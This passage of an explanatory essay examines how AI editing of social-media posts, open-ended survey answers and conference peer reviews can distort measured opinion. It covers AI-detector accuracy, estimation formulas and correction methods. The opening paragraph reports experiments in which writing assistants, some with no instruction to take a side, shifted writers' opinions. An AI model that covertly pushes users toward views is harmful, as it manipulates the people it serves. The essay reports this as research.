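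An ordinary assistant without such instructions would presumably follow the writer's argument more often. Its effect on opinions should be smaller in a single session, and may be close to zero on topics where it has no consistent lean. But the tests of improved posts found leans on several topics in models that nobody had told to take a side, so the effect is unlikely to be zero everywhere. Jakesch and colleagues point out that people use real assistants repeatedly, while their participants used one only once. Neither team measured whether opinions stay changed for weeks or months, so it is unclear whether the effects of repeated use would add up.

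Editing a finished draft should be less persuasive than suggesting the next sentence, because the writer has already worked out an argument. The assistants in these experiments supplied arguments while people were still deciding what to say, and neither experiment tested editing for comparison. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down some thoughts unaided. This habit also leaves an original to compare with the edited version.

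## Reading public opinion from text that may have been edited

Pollsters, companies and public agencies analyze large collections of posts and comments to learn what people think. If AI has toned down some of those texts or moved them toward one side, the results will be inaccurate even when every writer is sincere. The size of the error depends on how many texts AI edited, who wrote them, and how much each edit changed.

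### How much text AI has edited

The broadest recent count, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), ran an AI detector on 490,000 English-language pages from a web archive, 10,000 from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. In the latest snapshot, 10% of pages showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. That figure includes many old pages. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%.

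Only 10 to 15% of pages have a date, and Pew Research Center, which published the study, warns that these are not a random sample of the web. The archive also holds few pages that require a login, so the count leaves out much of social media. The rate varied by type of site, from about 9% for .com addresses to 5% for .org and 1% for .edu and .gov in the 2026 snapshots.

A bigger difficulty in studying opinion is that Pew's count mixes text that AI edited with text that AI generated. The detector scores each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and Pew counted every page that scored 0.2 or more. A complaint that someone wrote and AI polished therefore counts the same as a page that AI wrote from nothing. An analyst could reasonably discard the generated page, which may express nobody's opinion, but discarding the polished complaint would lose a real person's view. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric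 Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) uses a detector from the same family and treats scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited text and higher scores as generated text. Pew could publish a similar split from the scores it already has.

Requests to ChatGPT suggest that people use it more often to edit text than to write it from scratch. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to sort about a million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025. About two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to modify text the user had supplied. These included requests to translate, summarise or critique, so not all of them were for editing in the sense that matters here. Requests to edit or critique a text made up roughly a tenth of all messages. Users were sending 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, so if that share held, they were making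 about 260 million such requests daily.

Many of those texts were presumably emails and work documents that opinion researchers will never see. Chatterji's team counted editing requests but did not know which of the edited texts people published. Pew's count of published pages does not separate out the edited ones. The share of public posts that a person wrote and AI then edited is still unknown.

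### Why detectors miss edited text

Many detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since models tend to pick likelier words than people do. A text polished by AI keeps the writer's points, their order and often much of the wording, so the detector has only scattered cues of style to use.

Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested six detectors on answers from three surveys that people filled in before 2020. Language models either revised the real answers or wrote new ones from the question alone. The best detector for each survey reached an AUC (where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing) of 0.81 to 0.93 on the generated answers, but only 0.64 to 0.74 on the revised ones.

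Commercial detectors perform better on generated text, but they give conflicting results on polished text. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had models polish reviews of scientific papers from 2017 or earlier, with instructions to preserve the meaning. Two leading detectors then labelled the polished reviews.

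| Detector | "Human" | "Mixed" | "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 74.7% | 22.2% | 3.1% |
| GPTZero | 10.5% | 86.1% | 3.4% |

An analyst who used Pangram to remove AI-edited reviews would keep three-quarters of them. One who used GPTZero would remove nearly all of them.

Detectors can also err by attributing a person's opinion to a machine. Saha's team had models expand the main points of human reviews into full reviews about four times as long as those points. Pangram labelled 92.6% of the expanded reviews "AI", although their assessments came from human reviewers.

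Missed edits make it hard to estimate how common editing is. Suppose a detector flags 10% of a collection of recent posts, and wrongly flags 1% of unedited ones. If it catches a share *s* of the posts that AI has touched, the true share of such posts is

(0.10 − 0.01) ÷ (*s* − 0.01)

If Pangram flags 10% of the posts in a collection, the share that AI has touched depends on how people used it. Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully generated reviews in Saha's study, and at that rate the share would be about 9%. It gave 25.3% of the polished reviews a label other than "Human", and at that rate the share would be about 37%.

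A detector that gets the overall share about right can still be wrong about individual texts. Pew ran 62,370 of its pages through a second detector, and the two agreed on 96%. But most pages were plainly human, so high agreement was easy to reach. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect. If the two detectors flagged equally many pages, each flagged about 5%, and only around 63% of the pages flagged by one were also flagged by the other.

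This is one reason to estimate the share for a whole collection without judging any single text. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, did this by finding the mixture of human and AI reference texts that best explained the words in a collection. As a simplified example, suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 1.4% of the sentences in a collection. The AI share is then

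(1.4 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 10%

By this method, an estimated 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 was AI-written or substantially AI-modified. Edited text does contain words that are useful to the method. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint*, "notably" was 27 times as frequent in edited text as in human text. But the estimate's accuracy depends on the reference texts, so estimating the share of complaints that were lightly polished requires examples of such complaints.

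*MixDetect* (2026) instead estimates AI editing word by word. Its overall score is the share of words edited multiplied by the intensity of the editing, so a text with half its words edited at an intensity of 0.4 scores 0.2, the same as one with a fifth of its words edited at full intensity. In tests, the score rose after AI editing and hardly changed after human editing. The score would help to separate AI-polished texts from AI-generated ones, but it wouldn't identify the edits that matter most for opinion, because a single changed word can reverse a writer's position.

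### How edited text biases an average

Suppose the average sentiment of posts about a policy is −0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1, and that AI editing halves the intensity of any post. If nobody uses AI, an analyst measures −0.30. If people then start to edit 40% of posts, the average becomes

0.6 × (−0.30) + 0.4 × (−0.15) = −0.24

A chart of these averages would show anger fading by a fifth, although no one had changed their mind. In general, if *w* is the share of posts that AI edits and *k* is the fraction of the intensity that survives,

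measured average = true average × (1 − *w*(1 − *k*))

This assumes that angry and calm people are equally likely to use AI. Suppose instead that half the posts have a score of −0.6 and the other half a score of 0, which also gives an average of −0.30. If all the edited posts come from the angry half, the measured average is −0.18. If they all come from the calm half, it stays at −0.30. So even an analyst who knew that AI had edited 40% of posts would not know the size of the error.

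Editing can distort comparisons between groups even worse. In this invented example, younger people are angrier about the policy but use AI more, and editing again halves the intensity of the anger they express. Their writing could therefore look only slightly angrier than older people's, or even less angry.

| Group | True average | Share edited | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | −0.36 | 50% | −0.27 |
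| Older | −0.30 | 5% | −0.29 |

The analyst would conclude that older people are slightly angrier. The rates are made up, but a difference in AI use by age is realistic. Chatterji's team found that users under 26 sent nearly half of adults' messages to ChatGPT.

A larger sample doesn't help, because it reduces only random error. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 posts, the standard error is 0.05, and the usual 95% interval around −0.24 runs from about −0.34 to −0.14, which includes the true value. With 10,000 posts, the standard error is 0.005, and the interval runs from about −0.25 to −0.23, which excludes the true value.

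Counting positions instead of averaging sentiment has the same problem, but the error depends on how evenly opinion is split. Suppose 1,000 posts on a new gun law are split evenly for and against, and AI edits 40% of each side. Suppose also that editing reverses the position of 20% of the edited posts against the law and 2% of the edited posts in favour, rates within the ranges that Tsirtsis and colleagues found for gun control. Then 40 posts move into favour and 4 move out, so support appears to be 53.6%. If 90% of the original posts had been in favour, about 8 would move into favour and 7 out, and the count would be almost exactly right. A lean in the editing therefore does the most damage when opinion is closely divided, at least if people publish the reversed posts without noticing.

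This shows how an error could arise, but not how large it is today. Halving the intensity is probably a pessimistic assumption. If edits removed only a tenth, the measured average in the main example would be −0.29, and few analysts would care about the difference. Researchers who repeated earlier climate research on rephrased tweets did get different results, but they had rephrased the tweets themselves. Nobody appears to have measured how much AI editing has already distorted any published estimate of public opinion.

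### Open-ended survey answers

Survey researchers ask open-ended questions to hear people's views in their own words. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, surveyed about 800 people who take paid surveys on Prolific. Of these, 34% said they had used a language model at least once to help them answer open-ended questions. Fewer than 10% said they did so very often (Zulkey, 2024, *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*). Some people may have been reluctant to admit it, and the figures are now at least two years old.

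The most common reason for using AI was needing help expressing one's thoughts, which sounds more like editing than cheating. People were more likely to report using it if they were new to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated. Differences like these make the reversal in the age example possible.

Zhang's team compared human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with answers generated by language models, to see how AI might change what people write. The models' answers were more alike and more positive, especially on sensitive questions about social groups. People used more concrete and emotional language, and more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans, while the models' language was neutral and abstract.

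A researcher who studies prejudice could easily mistake the politeness of AI-generated answers for a decline in prejudice. Suppose 20% of people's own answers about some group contain dehumanising language, and generated answers never do. If models write 30% of the answers in a new survey, the measured rate drops to 14%. If Republicans do use AI more than Democrats, their answers about Democrats could also seem less hostile than Democrats' answers about them, even if the two parties are equally hostile to each other.

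The comparison is between human answers and fully generated ones, though, so it doesn't show what happens when someone writes a hostile answer and has AI tidy it up. Janet Xu, one of the researchers, told Zulkey that using AI to express one's own opinion, which may just sharpen it, is less serious than borrowing the model's account of what people think. Borrowing gives the researcher a "common tendency" in place of a personal view. But Chen and Chen found that polishing can remove hostility too, so a polished answer isn't necessarily reliable either.

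Survey designers, unlike researchers who collect tweets, can at least discourage people from using AI. According to Zulkey, asking participants not to use AI reduces its use. Researchers can also block pasting or ask for a voice recording. Clearer questions should help too, since many participants used AI when they found the instructions confusing.

Detection is easier for surveys too, if AI fills in the whole form. Wang and colleagues compared entire sets of answers and found that an AI agent imitating a respondent answered more of the optional questions than people did and varied the length of its answers less. A score based on such patterns raised the average AUC for detecting these agents from 0.61 to 0.75. These patterns don't appear when AI only revises a respondent's answers, because the revised answers keep their original length and cover the same questions.

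### Peer reviews at an AI conference

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, asks experts to review each submitted paper and publishes the reviews. The organisers rely on those reviews to learn what the experts think. For *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran Pangram's detector on the reviews for the 2026 conference. It labelled 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. Emi works for the company that sells the detector. Saha and colleagues think the 21% may be too high, because the detector often labels reviews that mix human and AI writing as fully AI-generated.

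*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compares two reviews of each of about 9,000 papers, one that Pangram labelled human and one that it labelled AI. The paper's abstract puts the AI reviews "a full point higher", but its results give averages of 4.43 and 4.13, a gap of 0.30 points. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports almost the same averages from Pangram's own analysis, 4.4 and 4.1, so the full point seems to be a mistake. Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would raise the average of all reviews by only about

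0.21 × 0.30 ≈ 0.06 points

though it could matter more for a borderline paper with two AI reviews.

The criteria also differed. Reproducibility came up 136% more often in the AI reviews than in the human ones, and scalability 84% more often, while human reviewers paid more attention to clarity and relevance. Relative figures like these can make modest gaps sound large. For example, 17% of human reviews listed clarity as a strength, and AI reviews were 32% less likely to do so, or about 12%. Still, the change in emphasis might matter more than a difference of a third of a point, because authors revise their papers to satisfy reviewers.

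Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that reviewers who used AI got better papers. It doesn't make the reviewers comparable, because they chose whether to use AI, just as the essay writers chose how much to use it. A reviewer who is unfamiliar with the subject may be more likely to let a model write the review, and may also be more generous when unsure. A reviewer who dislikes a paper may have plenty of objections and no need for help. Either tendency would make scores higher in the AI reviews even if the model didn't influence the reviewer's judgment.

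Emi goes further, arguing that reviewers must be handing over their judgment to AI, because if they used it only to phrase their own opinions, average scores would be the same with and without it. That follows only if reviewers who use AI would otherwise have given the same average scores as those who don't. Emi also found that scores rose steadily with the amount of AI in a review, but reviewers chose that amount, so the trend has the same weakness.

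Polishing can't explain the score gap, because reviewers enter the score as a number and editing the text doesn't change it. It could still explain the difference in criteria, which Saha's team has the data to test: thousands of old reviews paired with polished versions. Running the classifier for strengths and weaknesses on those pairs would show whether polishing alone makes a review say less about clarity and more about reproducibility. Self-selection couldn't explain the result, because the reviewers didn't choose whether their reviews were polished.

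### Older text as a baseline

The simplest correction is to compare new text with text from before ChatGPT, which works well for checking AI detectors. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022. Nearly all of those must have been false alarms, so the figure gives a rough error rate for the later snapshots. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) uses four surveys from 2021 in the same way.

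A baseline of posts from 2021 can reveal that the style of posts has since shifted, but it works much less well for correcting a measure of opinion. An analyst who attributes the whole difference between 2021 and 2026 to AI has to assume that opinion stayed the same, and whether it did is usually what they wanted to find out. The people who post, the topics they discuss and the platform's rules will also have changed, so the analyst needs other evidence to separate the effects of AI editing from everything else that happened in those five years.

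### Paired rewriting

An analyst can also take old posts on the same topic, run them through current AI tools and measure the average change, much as Sourati and colleagues did with texts by people whose traits they knew. The formula for the measured average then works in reverse:

true average = measured average ÷ (1 − *w*(1 − *k*))

The rewriting experiment measures *k*, the fraction of the intensity that remains after rewriting. The analyst also needs *w*, the share of posts that AI edited, which detectors are poor at estimating. The table shows how different assumptions change the interpretation of a measured average of −0.24.

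| Assumed share edited | Assumed intensity kept | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | −0.27 |
| 40% | 80% | −0.26 |
| 40% | 50% | −0.30 |
| 60% | 30% | −0.41 |

The corrected figures differ from one another by more than the original error of 0.06, so a careless correction could be worse than no correction. An honest analyst would report the full range of corrected figures.

The method also assumes that the test resembles real use, in which people choose among many models, write their own requests and reject some of the results. An estimate from one model may not apply to another, and companies update their products so often that any estimate will soon be out of date. Paired rewriting is probably most useful as a stress test. If a finding still holds after a model rewrites every post in the collection, an analyst doesn't need to know what share of the original posts were edited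 with AI.

### Surveys of the same authors

Asking writers for their views directly avoids the need to know what AI did to the text. Researchers could recruit people who post about a policy, ask them to mark their support on a scale, and compare those answers, which AI editing can't soften, with scores for the support expressed in their posts. If posts by heavy AI users seem milder than their answers would predict, and other people's posts don't, the difference is a reasonable estimate of how much AI softened the posts.

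The comparison with people who don't use AI is essential, since even without AI people often write more cautiously, or more angrily, than they feel. The method assumes that people who agree to a survey resemble those who refuse, that they report their AI use accurately, and that they fill in the form themselves. It also assumes that AI hasn't already changed their opinion. The experiments with biased writing suggestions give some reason to doubt that, so researchers should ask for opinions both before and after people write. A survey of a few thousand authors is feasible, but cost prevents researchers from covering every topic analysts follow.

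### Records of edits

The most direct evidence is the original draft, which researchers already have when they rephrase texts themselves. In *Identifying Public Response Topics to CDC COVID-19 Communications on Social Media*, Xin, Yin and colleagues (2026) had language models rephrase 25,027 public replies to posts by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, before sorting them into topics. The rephrased replies formed more coherent topics than the originals. Four experts gave them an average of 3.90 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, stance and tone, with lower ratings when the models had made the language more formal. Xin's team advises reading the originals alongside the rephrased versions, especially when anger, sarcasm or distrust matters.

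Most people who analyse posts can compare them with the original drafts only if the company behind the writing tool keeps the drafts and shares them. A platform with a built-in editor could store both versions and report the average change for each topic. These averages would be unreliable if writers pasted in drafts from another chatbot, because the drafts would not be their own work. They would also miss edits made elsewhere, and people who use the built-in tool may differ from those who don't.

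Privacy is a real objection, but it can perhaps be met. Chatterji and colleagues classified their million messages without any person reading them, by removing personal details and passing the messages to a model that returned only a category. The same kind of system could score a draft and its edited version for sentiment or stance and release only averages.

Disclosure by the writer is a weaker substitute. ICLR required reviewers who used a language model to say so. These disclosures show which reviews to examine, but they don't include a draft, and they depend on the honesty of people who may have broken the rules.
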